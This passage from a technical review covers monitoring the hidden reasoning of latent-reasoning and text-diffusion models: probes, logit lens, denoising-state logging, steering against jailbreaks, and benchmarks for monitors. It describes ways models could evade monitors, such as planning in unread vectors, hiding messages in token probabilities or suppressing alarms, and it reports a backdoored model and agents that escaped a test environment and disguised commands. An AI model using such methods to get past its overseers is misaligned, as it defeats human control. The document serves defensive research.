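The probe was the most consistent monitor. On the original tasks, its score was the best or within 0.02 of the best for every kind of model. In mathematics, logit-lens tokens raised the text classifier's score on both latent models from 0.81 to 0.89, close to its score on written reasoning. On ECQA, the tokens didn't help, and the text classifier still scored far below the probe on CODI.

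SIM-CoT's decoder hardly helped on either task. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, it translated the first three vectors as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". On the math task, it wrote well-formed equations, but many were repetitive or had little to do with the problem. One possible reason is that it was trained to reproduce the reference solution, which is the same whether or not the model used the hint.

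The monitors still worked fairly well on new mathematics data, but not on new everyday questions. SIM-CoT's probe scored 0.85 on SVAMP and only 0.53 on SIQA, barely better than guessing. Flagging every answer that matched the hint would have scored 0.63. The score of the probe on the model without reasoning fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.88, so the type of question isn't the whole explanation.

### Why mathematics is easier to monitor

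Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to whether the reasoning supports the answer. In one example, the model wrote "16/20\*100=80" as its last step and then gave the hinted answer, 60. In mathematics, the answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and 4% of the others. On ECQA, where they counted a mismatch if the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, the rates were 26% and 7%.

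These rates explain much of the text monitors' performance. A monitor that only checked for a mismatch would have an AUROC of (0.79 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.88 in mathematics and (0.26 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.60 on ECQA. Many arguments can support the same everyday answer, so the model can easily write one that fits the hint. Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch in the hint-reliant ECQA cases by replacing their reasoning with reasoning from random questions, and the classifier's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

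A text monitor can't compare a latent model's answer with its reasoning steps because the steps aren't written down. In mathematics, the logit lens recovers some of them because an intermediate result is often a single number. A reason like "comforters are usually in the bedroom" doesn't fit in one token, and on ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions, the tokens that the logit lens most often produced for CODI were words like "typically" and "especially".

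### Finding intermediate results in the vectors

Other studies confirm that latent vectors can hold intermediate results in mathematics. In an example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, a woman solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Three of a Coconut model's vectors decoded to 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer. Across four models, they found a complete reference solution in the vectors for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems and 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. Solutions to other problems, used as a control, appeared at most 8% of the time. For three of the models, however, the search had to take the starting numbers from the question. Without them, it succeeded for only 8% to 17% of correctly answered problems.

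Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that needs no reference solution. It starts with a calculation that could have produced a decoded number, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the decoded number changes as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a full solution in 93% of the cases where the model answered correctly when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. An investigator could use this method on suspicious runs, but it works only for steps that have a predictable numerical result.

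A model doesn't necessarily use a number that can be decoded from its vectors. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of multiplication and addition. For two-step problems, they could decode the intermediate result from all six vectors. They then changed an early input, which made the model's answer wrong, and copied in activations from the correct run at one position at a time. This restored the right answer up to 100% of the time at the marker before the vectors, about 80% at the first vector, and about 70% at the second. Copying at later vectors never helped, even though the number could still be decoded there. In problems with four or more steps, they could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results.

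Even a regular pattern in the readings can mislead. Shen and colleagues noticed that CODI's intermediate results alternated with apparently meaningless vectors, and suggested that these vectors might be transitional states in the calculation. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found similar alternation in control models that had never trained on latent reasoning, so the pattern can't be evidence of what CODI learned from its training.

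Sometimes the vectors barely affect the model's answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models gave almost the same answers on two logic datasets when they skipped latent reasoning. Cui and colleagues found that CODI still solved about 30% of GSM8k problems without any latent steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect, while similar changes to written steps had a large one. Before building a monitor for the vectors, a designer should remove or replace them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the relevant computation happens elsewhere, probably while the model reads the prompt or writes the answer.

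### Probing a deliberately misaligned model

Results on mathematics problems and hints provide little evidence about harmful plans. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut version of GPT-2 on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. One trigger in the prompt was meant to start immoral latent reasoning, and a second allowed that reasoning to affect the output.

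With the first trigger alone, the model still chose moral actions 91.7% of the time, close to its 94.2% without triggers. With both, it chose immoral actions 87.6% of the time. Ramjee trained a separate probe for each latent vector to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, then tested the probes on prompts with only the first trigger, where the output looked normal. Their AUROC was 0.951 at the first vector and fell steadily to 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it, so monitors should concentrate on the early vectors.

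A simpler explanation is that the probe detected only a trace of the first trigger, which was present in all the positive examples and absent from all the negative ones, in both training and testing. Such a probe would pass the test, and its score would also fall if the trace faded over the six vectors. Adding a dummy trigger that leads to no immoral reasoning would help separate the two explanations. Without that control, the result is good evidence that a latent vector can carry information that the output doesn't show, but weaker evidence that a probe can recognise immoral reasoning.

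The two studies also differ on where monitors should read. Ferreira and colleagues got their best results from the answer tokens, which come after the latent reasoning has ended. A monitor reading them can still hold back an agent's command, but it can't interrupt the planning. When they restricted the monitors to the reasoning itself, probes on the vectors mostly did better than logit-lens text for the latent models in mathematics. A designer could therefore run probes on every vector as well as on the answer, which adds little computation when there are only six vectors.

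### How far the hint study generalises

The study's main strength is that it compares kinds of reasoning using models with the same base and the same test. It shows that removing written reasoning doesn't always make a behaviour undetectable. But the latent reasoning it tested was only six vectors in a model with a billion parameters, so the result may not extend to an agent that plans for thousands of steps. Both latent methods also train on written solutions, which may be why the logit lens works on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that it may fail on models with weaker ties to natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pre-training.

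Fine-tuning the models to use hints also confounds hint use with question difficulty. The hint was always correct, and the models that relied on it most repeated it nearly every time. For those models, *Y* is 1 almost exactly when the model would have got the question wrong without it. A monitor could score well by recognising questions that are too hard for the model, without detecting any use of the hint. This might explain why a classifier that saw no reasoning reached 0.87 in mathematics, and why the probe worked so well on a model that doesn't reason before it answers. Comparing cases with and without hint use among equally difficult questions would show how much of the signal remains.

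A model that hides its aims might also behave differently from one that simply learned to copy hints. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether, after reinforcement learning, latent vectors would still reveal that a model relies on hints. They also note that probes on latent states are vulnerable to attacks that disguise activations.

### Reserving some latent steps for monitoring

Because the activations retained the signal, Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some of a model's latent steps and training them directly for monitorability. They haven't built such a model. One way to do it would be to add a seventh vector, *z*₇, to CODI's six and train a small classifier on it together with the model:

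- *p* = sigmoid(*w* · *z*₇ + *b*)
- total loss = CODI's loss − *λ* × (*Y* log *p* + (1 − *Y*) log(1 − *p*))

The number *λ* sets the weight of the monitoring term. Unlike a probe added after training, this term would change the model itself to put information about the hint in a known place. The other six vectors would stay free for reasoning, which matters because Cui and colleagues found that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but also limits how many possible solutions a model's vectors can represent at once.

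SIM-CoT's results suggest training the reserved step on the property being monitored, since training vectors to reproduce plausible text didn't improve monitoring. If designers also want a readable report, they could train the step through the model's own output layer. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) does this for blocks of latent reasoning, and notes that with a separate decoder, the training signal no longer passes directly through the layer that generates the answer. Nobody has tested whether training through the output layer makes monitoring easier.

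The main weakness is that the model could plan in the free vectors while the reserved vector reported nothing unusual. Training would teach the model to report the behaviours in the training set. Developers can label reliance on hints by running a question twice, but they have no similar way to label deception. Later training could make this worse if developers penalised the model whenever *z*₇ raised an alarm, because the model could learn to suppress the alarm instead of changing its behaviour. It would be safer to train *z*₇ only to report accurately and to monitor the other vectors with a separate probe that is not used in training. The reserved vector would be worth having only if it caught behaviours missing from its training data more often than an ordinary probe did.

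Ferreira and colleagues also mention hybrids that mix latent and written reasoning. For example, a model might write a sentence after every ten vectors, which would give a text monitor something to read. But this wouldn't limit opaque serial depth to ten passes, because the keys and values of earlier vectors stay in the cache, where later latent steps can read them directly. To enforce that limit, the software would have to delete those cache entries after each sentence and make the model continue from the text alone.

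## Text diffusion models: reading the states between denoising steps

Unlike the latent-reasoning models above, which pass only a vector from one step to the next, a text diffusion model also passes on a draft of the text. It starts with a block of meaningless tokens and rewrites the whole block several times until the text is readable, a process called denoising.

DiffusionGemma is an experimental open-weight model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026. It writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases, and was fine-tuned from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that writes one token at a time. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma needs about 12 passes per canvas and writes roughly 1,500 tokens a second for a single user on one graphics processor. The original model writes 204 tokens a second, or 303 with a standard speedup method.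 DiffusionGemma scores lower on most benchmarks, but some developers will accept that for the speed.

### How a canvas becomes text

The model first processes the prompt and stores its keys and values. The software then fills the canvas with random tokens and repeats these steps:

- The model processes all 256 positions at once. Each position can attend to the prompt and to every other position, including later ones.
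- For each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws a candidate token.
- The software keeps the candidates the model is most certain about and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

Certainty here means low entropy. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. The software goes through the positions from lowest to highest entropy and keeps a candidate if the entropies of the positions before it add up to no more than 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9, it keeps the first three candidates and replaces the fourth. It chooses again at every step, so a token kept at step 4 can be replaced at step 5.

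The process stops when average entropy is very low and the most likely tokens haven't changed since the previous step, or after 48 steps. The model then processes the finished text and starts a new canvas, with earlier canvases fixed.

### What passes between steps

The draft tokens are readable. The model also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position, which mixes the vectors of all the tokens it was considering there:

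- *S* = softmax(logits / *τ*) × *W*

Here *W* is the embedding matrix, which holds the input vector for each token. The temperature *τ* starts at 0.8 and would fall to about 0.4 by step 48. A lower temperature gives likely tokens a larger share.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words: "delete", with the vector (4, 0), "archive", with (0, 4), and "keep", with (−4, 0). At one position in a coding agent's command, their logits are 2, 1 and 0. With *τ* = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06:

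- *S* = 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.21 × (0, 4) + 0.06 × (−4, 0) = (2.68, 0.84)

With *τ* = 0.4, the probabilities would be 0.918, 0.075 and 0.006, and *S* would be (3.65, 0.30), closer to the vector for "delete". At the next step, a small network transforms *S*, and the model adds the result to the draft token's vector.

The draft shows at most one of the three words. If the model is too uncertain, the draft shows a random token instead, while *S* still carries the model's guesses. A monitor that read only the drafts would see random tokens wherever the model hadn't settled on a word.

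The self-conditioning vectors don't carry over to the next canvas. The model processes the finished tokens from scratch and starts the new canvas with these vectors set to zero. Unreadable computation can therefore build up over at most 48 steps, however long the answer is.

### Testing whether the vectors are readable

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers examined the model in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, published in the same month as the model. They first used Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program to calculate the model's opaque serial depth, once with the states between steps counted as readable and once as unreadable:

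| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable states | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable states, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

If the states are unreadable, a rough formula gives a ratio of about 48, one for each step. The program's ratio is lower, at 28.6, probably because it also counts sorting operations in the mixture-of-experts layers, which add depth but no reasoning. The model usually takes only 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the program's ratio to between 7 and 10. A control design should still assume 48 steps, because the model's own uncertainty determines when it stops.

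To find out which figure applies, the researchers restricted what the vectors could carry. They kept only the most likely tokens in the mixture at every step and position, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. In the example with *τ* = 0.4, a 3% threshold would keep "delete" and "archive" but not "keep".

They then ran benchmarks in coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The model's scores didn't drop when they kept only the top eight tokens at each position, or only the tokens with a probability above 3%, so these tasks didn't require whatever else the vectors contained.

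An operator could turn the test into a safeguard by leaving the restriction on permanently. Less likely tokens could then no longer carry a hidden message. The exact probabilities of the kept tokens still could, because the restriction doesn't change them and a list of tokens doesn't show what a difference between 0.21 and 0.22 might mean. If performance held, the operator could also round the probabilities to leave less room for a message.

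### What the likely tokens were

A short list of tokens is useful to a monitor only if the tokens have their ordinary meanings. The researchers therefore ran 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, for the full 48 steps per canvas. They checked whether each kept token matched the final text in one of four ways:

- It was the final token at that position.
- It was a final token at most ten positions away.
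- It was similar to the final token at that position, meaning among the 50 tokens with the closest vectors.
- It was similar to a final token nearby.

With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fitted one of these descriptions even in the first steps. So most of what passed between steps was guesses about the text the model was going to write.

The top-eight rule did much worse, although it preserved performance equally well. Late in the process, the model often gives nearly all the probability to one token, so the other seven are nearly arbitrary. They may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning, so the 3% threshold is the better choice for a monitor.

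The matching rule is loose, but chance matches are too rare to explain the result. The rule accepts at most about 1,070 tokens per position from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a random token would match about 0.4% of the time. Common words such as "the" would match by chance more often. A match shows that a token resembles the final text, but not that the token has its ordinary meaning for the model.

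Companies that report depth could still disagree about which figure to publish, because DiffusionGemma's vectors would probably count as unreadable under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, regardless of the restriction test's result.

### Readable states and unclear algorithms

The researchers distinguish variable transparency, which means that people can understand snapshots of the model's state, from algorithmic transparency, which means that they can use the snapshots to work out how the model reached its output. The restriction test is evidence only for variable transparency. The technical report cites the study as showing that the model keeps its algorithmic transparency, but the researchers' own summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, warns that readable variables don't necessarily make the algorithm understandable.

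Case studies show that DiffusionGemma doesn't always reason in the order its text reads. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one step that nothing would follow position 55, before it had settled on most of the words. The final answer was 50 tokens long. When writing code, it often settled on the main loop before the variable names and comments above it.

In another test, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning that followed the answer and changed the 9 to the correct answer, 8. The finished text does not show this change. Such corrections sometimes fail because an early guess can become fixed before the reasoning is complete.

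The model can also settle on a word before settling on its position. While writing a function to check brackets, it spread the probability of the word "bracket" over many neighbouring positions. The researchers call this token smearing. In the square-number example, the model briefly held two versions of the whole answer, one with a two-digit number and one with a single-digit number, so the later words in the two versions were offset by one position. The researchers call this sequence smearing. They saw the model use it only to handle spacing, and found no convincing case of it holding two answers with different meanings. A model that could hold two such answers would be harder to monitor, because a list of likely tokens at each position doesn't show which tokens belong together.

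The most important case for a control design is one where the final text leaves out a step the model needed. Researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When the model succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so a monitor that read only the final text would miss the 3.

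### What to log and when to read it

A company could record the likely tokens at every step. Recording eight tokens per position over 12 steps, at six bytes for each token and its probability, takes about 147 kilobytes per canvas. A run of 100,000 tokens would take about 58 megabytes, which is easy to store but would take a language model a lot of compute to read. The researchers suggest leaving out tokens that match or resemble the final text, so that a monitor would see only the unusual ones. They haven't tested whether this helps.

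How early a monitor can usefully read a draft depends on when the draft's tokens become final. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded the step at which DiffusionGemma first accepted each token. They scored the order of acceptance on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no consistent direction. Mathematics, code, factual answers and open-ended writing scored between 0.43 and 0.60. JSON, which agents often use to call tools, scored −0.04, and the model accepted both tokens in the same step for 72% of JSON token pairs.

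The start of a tool call therefore may not appear before the dangerous part. Early drafts are also unreliable, because in 380 of 600 runs the model withdrew at least one token it had accepted. The safest time for a monitor to decide is when the canvas is finished. In vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), the serving software releases the canvas's 256 tokens only once they stop changing, so an operator could add a check there. At about 14 milliseconds per step, a 12-step canvas takes roughly a sixth of a second, so a slow text monitor would cancel much of the speed advantage. For an agent, holding only the finished command would again avoid slowing generation.

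The model's certainty is a poor substitute for a monitor. Asaria and colleagues found that certainty predicted correct answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.75, but on factual questions its AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

### How well text monitors work on DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's researchers also tested DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 with the public tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some, a monitor had to tell from the model's full response whether a hint or an opinion in the prompt had changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor had to find the theorem that the solution depended on. The two models were about equally easy to monitor.

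DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every test, which would normally make monitoring harder, so the result is somewhat better than it looks. But the result covers only six of the 12 datasets. In five of the others, at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the prompt. In the remaining one, which tests whether a model lies about completing a task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing to detect.

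The answers also ran over many canvases. Between canvases, the model works like an ordinary one, writing one block and then reading it back. The comparison so far gives little information about reasoning that fits in a single canvas, where the out-of-order behaviour occurs. Tests with answers under 256 tokens would fill this gap, which will matter more if developers make canvases larger.

An operator can also avoid the problem for the riskiest steps by having DiffusionGemma write one token at a time. In this mode, the model has Gemma 4's depth but runs at about a seventh of its diffusion speed. Its benchmark scores are mostly higher than in diffusion mode, though still below Gemma 4's. The operator could use diffusion for ordinary work and switch modes when an agent is about to run a command.

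### What further training could change

The researchers say their findings depend on this model's design and training. The softmax and the embedding matrix push the vectors towards those of real tokens, a constraint that would be absent in a model that passed on its last activations directly. They also warn that extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes could make the states much harder to read.

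DiffusionGemma has already had some reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers and trained the model to need fewer denoising steps. This training made answers nearly half as long and raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. According to the technical report, more of it kept making the model faster even after rewards had stopped rising. Developers therefore have a reason to continue it well beyond the point that Google DeepMind's researchers tested.

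After heavy reinforcement learning, a developer would have to repeat at least these measurements:

- The restriction test. If scores now fall with the 3% threshold, the model has started to use information in the unlikely tokens.
- The comparison with the final text. Suppose the model learned to give "purple" a 10% probability whenever it suspected a test. The restriction test would miss this, because it keeps the token, but the share of tokens unrelated to the text would rise.
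- The length of the written reasoning and the number of steps. More steps allow more computation between finished texts.
- The text monitor's recall, separately for answers that fit into one canvas.

The restriction test should include tasks that matter for control, such as carrying out a hidden second task. The published benchmarks measure ordinary ability, which a model could keep under the restriction while losing only a hidden plan. The researchers suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to plan during denoising and hide the plan from its answer, to test whether these measurements can detect such a model.

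### Probes across the denoising steps

The computation inside each denoising step isn't readable, even if the states between steps are. The researchers had trouble getting the logit lens to work on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, and they list natural language autoencoders as something to try. There is more evidence that probes work, but it comes from other models.

In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts in four versions of LLaDA, a family of open diffusion models that start from blank tokens instead of random ones. They compared a linear probe on the last denoising step with one on the average over all steps. The table gives macro-F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

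| Model | Last step | Average over steps | Two-stage monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 89.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 83.5 |

Reading all the steps helped in three of the four models. The two-stage monitor in the last column also uses how the score changes, by counting "hesitation" steps, where the linear probe's score is close to its cut-off. For example, if any score within 0.5 of a cut-off of zero counts as close, then six steps with scores of 2.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6 include three hesitation steps. When the count exceeds a limit, a larger probe examines that part of the process. On one dataset, 64% to 88% of the prompts passed to the larger probe were deliberate attacks, compared with 47% overall.

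On prompts from new datasets, a small language model trained as a monitor did better than the two-stage monitor, scoring 80.4 and 74.5 compared with at most 75.3 and 70.5. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could write prompts that keep hesitation low and so avoid the second probe. Since the labels describe users' prompts, the study doesn't show that a probe can detect a plan the model forms while denoising.

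Other tools may need separate versions for settled and unsettled positions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains one sparse autoencoder on blank positions and another on positions that already contain text. The corresponding split in DiffusionGemma would be between kept tokens and random ones.

### Steering while the text takes shape

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) takes a steering direction from a single pass over the prompt and applies it during the denoising steps. Every position can attend to the whole prompt, so a useful direction may come from an early token as well as the last one.

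A fixed strength may be wrong for most steps, however. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found that signs of harm in LLaDA's activations were weak in early steps and grew stronger later. Their method measures a harm score *s* at every step and adjusts the edit:

- *g* = (*s* − *θ*) / *δ*, limited to the range from 0 to 1
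- *h*′ = *h* + *gαv*, at blank positions only

With a threshold *θ* of 1 and a transition width *δ* of 2, a score of 2 gives an edit at half strength, and a score of 1 or less gives no edit.

Steering blank positions doesn't remove harmful tokens the model has already written. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of risky tokens were still risky 32 steps later. Lee and colleagues therefore run a small classifier after the first block of 32 tokens. If it detects harm, the software blanks out that block and 80% of the prompt, and the model rewrites the block with steering. Blanking the prompt disrupts the attack, but it could also remove instructions a legitimate user needs.

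On LLaDA-8B, this defence cut the average success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 41–50% to 23–26%. An attack designed for diffusion models, which places blanks inside harmful text for the model to fill in, still succeeded 63–70% of the time. On Dream-7B, the defence reduced the average only from about 20% to 18%, and a simple safety reminder in the prompt worked better.

Neither steering study tested DiffusionGemma, where an edit would have to pass through a narrower channel between steps. The forum post *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* compares the model's repeated steps to a looped transformer. A looped transformer carries an added vector into its next pass, but DiffusionGemma carries over only draft tokens and mixtures of token vectors, both calculated from its predictions. An edit that doesn't change the predictions therefore disappears at the end of the step, so an engineer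 would probably have to repeat it. The engineer could also edit the mixture directly, for example by removing the vector for "delete" before the next step. This would be easier to understand than most steering vectors, but the model could restore the word from the surrounding text.

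## Testing a monitor and an intervention on one architecture

Researchers usually judge a probe by how well it separates harmful cases from harmless ones, and an edit by how much it changes the model's behaviour. A control design joins the two with a decision rule, and the combination can fail even when each part does well on its own test.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions, and trained probes to predict whether the agent would follow them. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a cut-off meant to cause false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including many that would cause far too many false alarms, while a deployed design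 uses only one.

### How ObserverBench judges an internal estimate

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, a benchmark published in September, compares internal estimates by the decisions they lead to. An "observer" reads the model and produces an estimate, and a "controller" turns the estimate into an action. For each task, Erramilli fixes five things before comparing any observers:

- the target, such as whether a request exceeds the user's permissions
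- the information the observer may read, and who could alter or fake it
- the permitted actions, such as editing activations or blocking a request
- the decision rule, and the loss that each kind of mistake causes
- the operating conditions, including how common attacks are and how many interventions the controller can afford

For the coding agent, the target could be whether its next command deletes data outside its task. The controller might hold at most 2% of commands, with a loss of 100 for each missed deletion and 1 for each needless delay. Every observer is then tested with the same controller on the same unseen cases. The unedited model also has to pass the basic task first, since nobody can measure damage to an ability it lacks.

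The benchmark has three modes. In closed-loop control, software repeatedly estimates a property and edits the activations until the estimate reaches a goal. Suppose the goal is 1, the estimate and the true value both start at 0, and each edit halves the estimated gap. After ten edits the estimate is 0.999. If each edit moves the true value only 80% as far as the estimate, the true value is stuck at 0.8, although the controller has almost nothing left to correct. Erramilli derives the general rule for linear systems:

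- true error = error still reported − starting mismatch − *ρ* × change in the estimate

The starting mismatch is the true value minus the estimate before any edit, and *ρ* is the true response to an edit divided by the estimated response, minus 1. In the example, *ρ* is −0.2 and the true error is 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999, or about 0.2. In 12 small transformers, the rule's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors, even though the layers after the edit weren't linear. A designer who steers a looped transformer on every pass could run into the same problem, but can measure the true response beforehand with small test edits.

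In effect prediction, the observer predicts what several candidate edits would do and picks one for all prompts. Suppose the goal is to lower a token's score by 1. An edit that lowers it by 1 on every prompt has the same average effect as one that leaves it unchanged on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, but the second edit misses the goal on every prompt. In GPT-2, an observer that accounted for interactions between attention heads predicted average effects 19% more accurately than one that didn't, but the edits it chose were hardly better. Training an observer to predict the loss instead of average effects reduced the loss by 18.5%.

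With a goal of 1, the edits chosen by the loss-trained observer beat making no edit by 11%, but with a goal of 0.5, their loss was 46% higher than with no edit. A steering design should therefore always include "no edit" among its options.

### Where activations beat text and output

The third mode, safety triage, covers designs that can act on only some requests. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B handled requests to read, change or delete files. Half of the requests were outside the user's permissions. The controller blocked the 10% of requests with the highest scores, sent the next 10% for review and allowed the rest.

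| What the observer used | Average loss | Share of risk missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (allow every request) | 5.010 | 100% |
| Requested action only | 3.176 | 62% |
| Activation probe | 3.334 | 67% |
| Activation probe × severity | 2.155 | 43% |
| Text classifier × severity | 2.032 | 41% |
| Model's output scores × severity | 1.744 | 35% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.740 | 35% |

The activation probe had an AUROC of 1, but did worse than an observer that saw only the requested action, because it ranked an unauthorised read as highly as an unauthorised deletion. Multiplying its score by the severity of the action lowered its AUROC to 0.954 but cut its loss by about a third. Qwen's output scores did almost as well as perfect knowledge, so the probe was unnecessary. That result depends on the model cooperating, since Erramilli asked it directly whether each request was authorised.

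Activations did help in the other task, finding backdoors in submitted programs. The table shows the average number of backdoors missed, out of about 15, when 1% of programs contained one and the controller could audit 2%.

| What the observer used | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while reading the program | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Activations next to a request for a verdict | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
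| Output scores with a trained classifier | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Text classifier | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Model's answer to a simple prompt | 11.9 | 14.9 | 12.2 |

The best probe beat every text and output method on all three models, but the best position for reading activations differed between models. Qwen3.5-9B combines recurrent and attention layers and Gemma 2 uses only attention, yet the best position in both was next to the request for a verdict. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and a designer has to repeat the comparison on each model. Erramilli used attacks that didn't adapt to the monitor, and none of the tasks used a looped, latent-reasoning or diffusion model.

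### Tests to run on the model itself

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) shows how to compare a probe fairly with text-only monitors. It scored a probe, a language-model monitor and a trained word-count classifier on the same agent calls, some of which leaked a secret. It compared each call only with others from the same scenario and round, so a monitor that merely recognised the scenario would score 0.5. Erramilli also recommends checking whether the model's output probabilities are enough, and whether the signal remains when nobody asks the model for a verdict. In a latent-reasoning or diffusion model, the text baseline should include any tokens that people can decode from the intermediate states.

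Probes can fail on inputs unlike their training data. Some of Google DeepMind's Gemini probes failed on long prompts, and a probe on a latent-reasoning model did little better than chance on new everyday questions. More varied training data can help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 mostly artificial transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on agents with a secret side task. After each tool call, software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

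On two sets of agent tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The practical difference was larger, since the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 text monitor when both flagged 1% of harmless steps. However, the text monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning and had no comparable training.

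The type of probe mattered most on Kimi K3, a model with mostly recurrent layers. Probes that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98, while a set of linear probes on a single token reached 0.89. On the other large models, all probe types scored within 0.05 of each other. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't establish that the recurrent layers caused the gap, but a designer shouldn't assume that a linear probe is enough on such a model.

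**Long agent tasks.** False alarms add up when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, it flags 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. Even at 1% per step, it flags 39% of harmless 50-step tasks. The designer should therefore set the cut-off on whole tasks. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless tasks, *m*, that can support a cut-off with false alarm rate *α*, where *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong:

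- *m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

With *δ* = 0.05, setting a cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate takes 59 harmless tasks, and a 1% rate takes 299. Gao had only 23 for a test on browser agents, too few to set any cut-off. Even with enough tasks, the rate isn't guaranteed to hold in new conditions. On AgentDojo, cut-offs intended for 10% produced false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases. For recurrent models, the test should also vary the time between the harmful event and the probe's reading, since the state may decay in between.

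Tests should include real incidents as well as induced ones, because a model that follows an instruction to sabotage may differ internally from one that decides to do so. As a step towards natural cases, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on false answers that Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions without being told to lie. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They also trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, for whom the model behaved normally. A test therefore has to recreate the conditions in which the misbehaviour happens.

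Developers can now test their probes on real incidents. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. A developer could rerun such an incident through the model, using logs that the agents couldn't alter, and score every step with its probe. Incidents used for testing shouldn't be in the probe's training set. Because there are few incidents, the estimate of the probe's recall will be imprecise. A probe that catches ten out of ten could still have a true recall of only 74%, at 95% confidence.

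To measure damage to ordinary work, the designer should run the complete design on harmless tasks and record how often the agent still succeeds. Useful baselines are no intervention and interventions made equally often but at random moments. A method that predicts well can still fail as an intervention. Gao cites earlier work in which a monitor had an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its warnings made the agent succeed less often. *Lagged Coupling* found that steering along directions from near-perfect probes barely changed the model's answers.

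A monitor that passes all these tests may still fail against an uncooperative model, because models can be trained, and sometimes instructed, to make activation monitors less reliable.

### Which changes call for new tests

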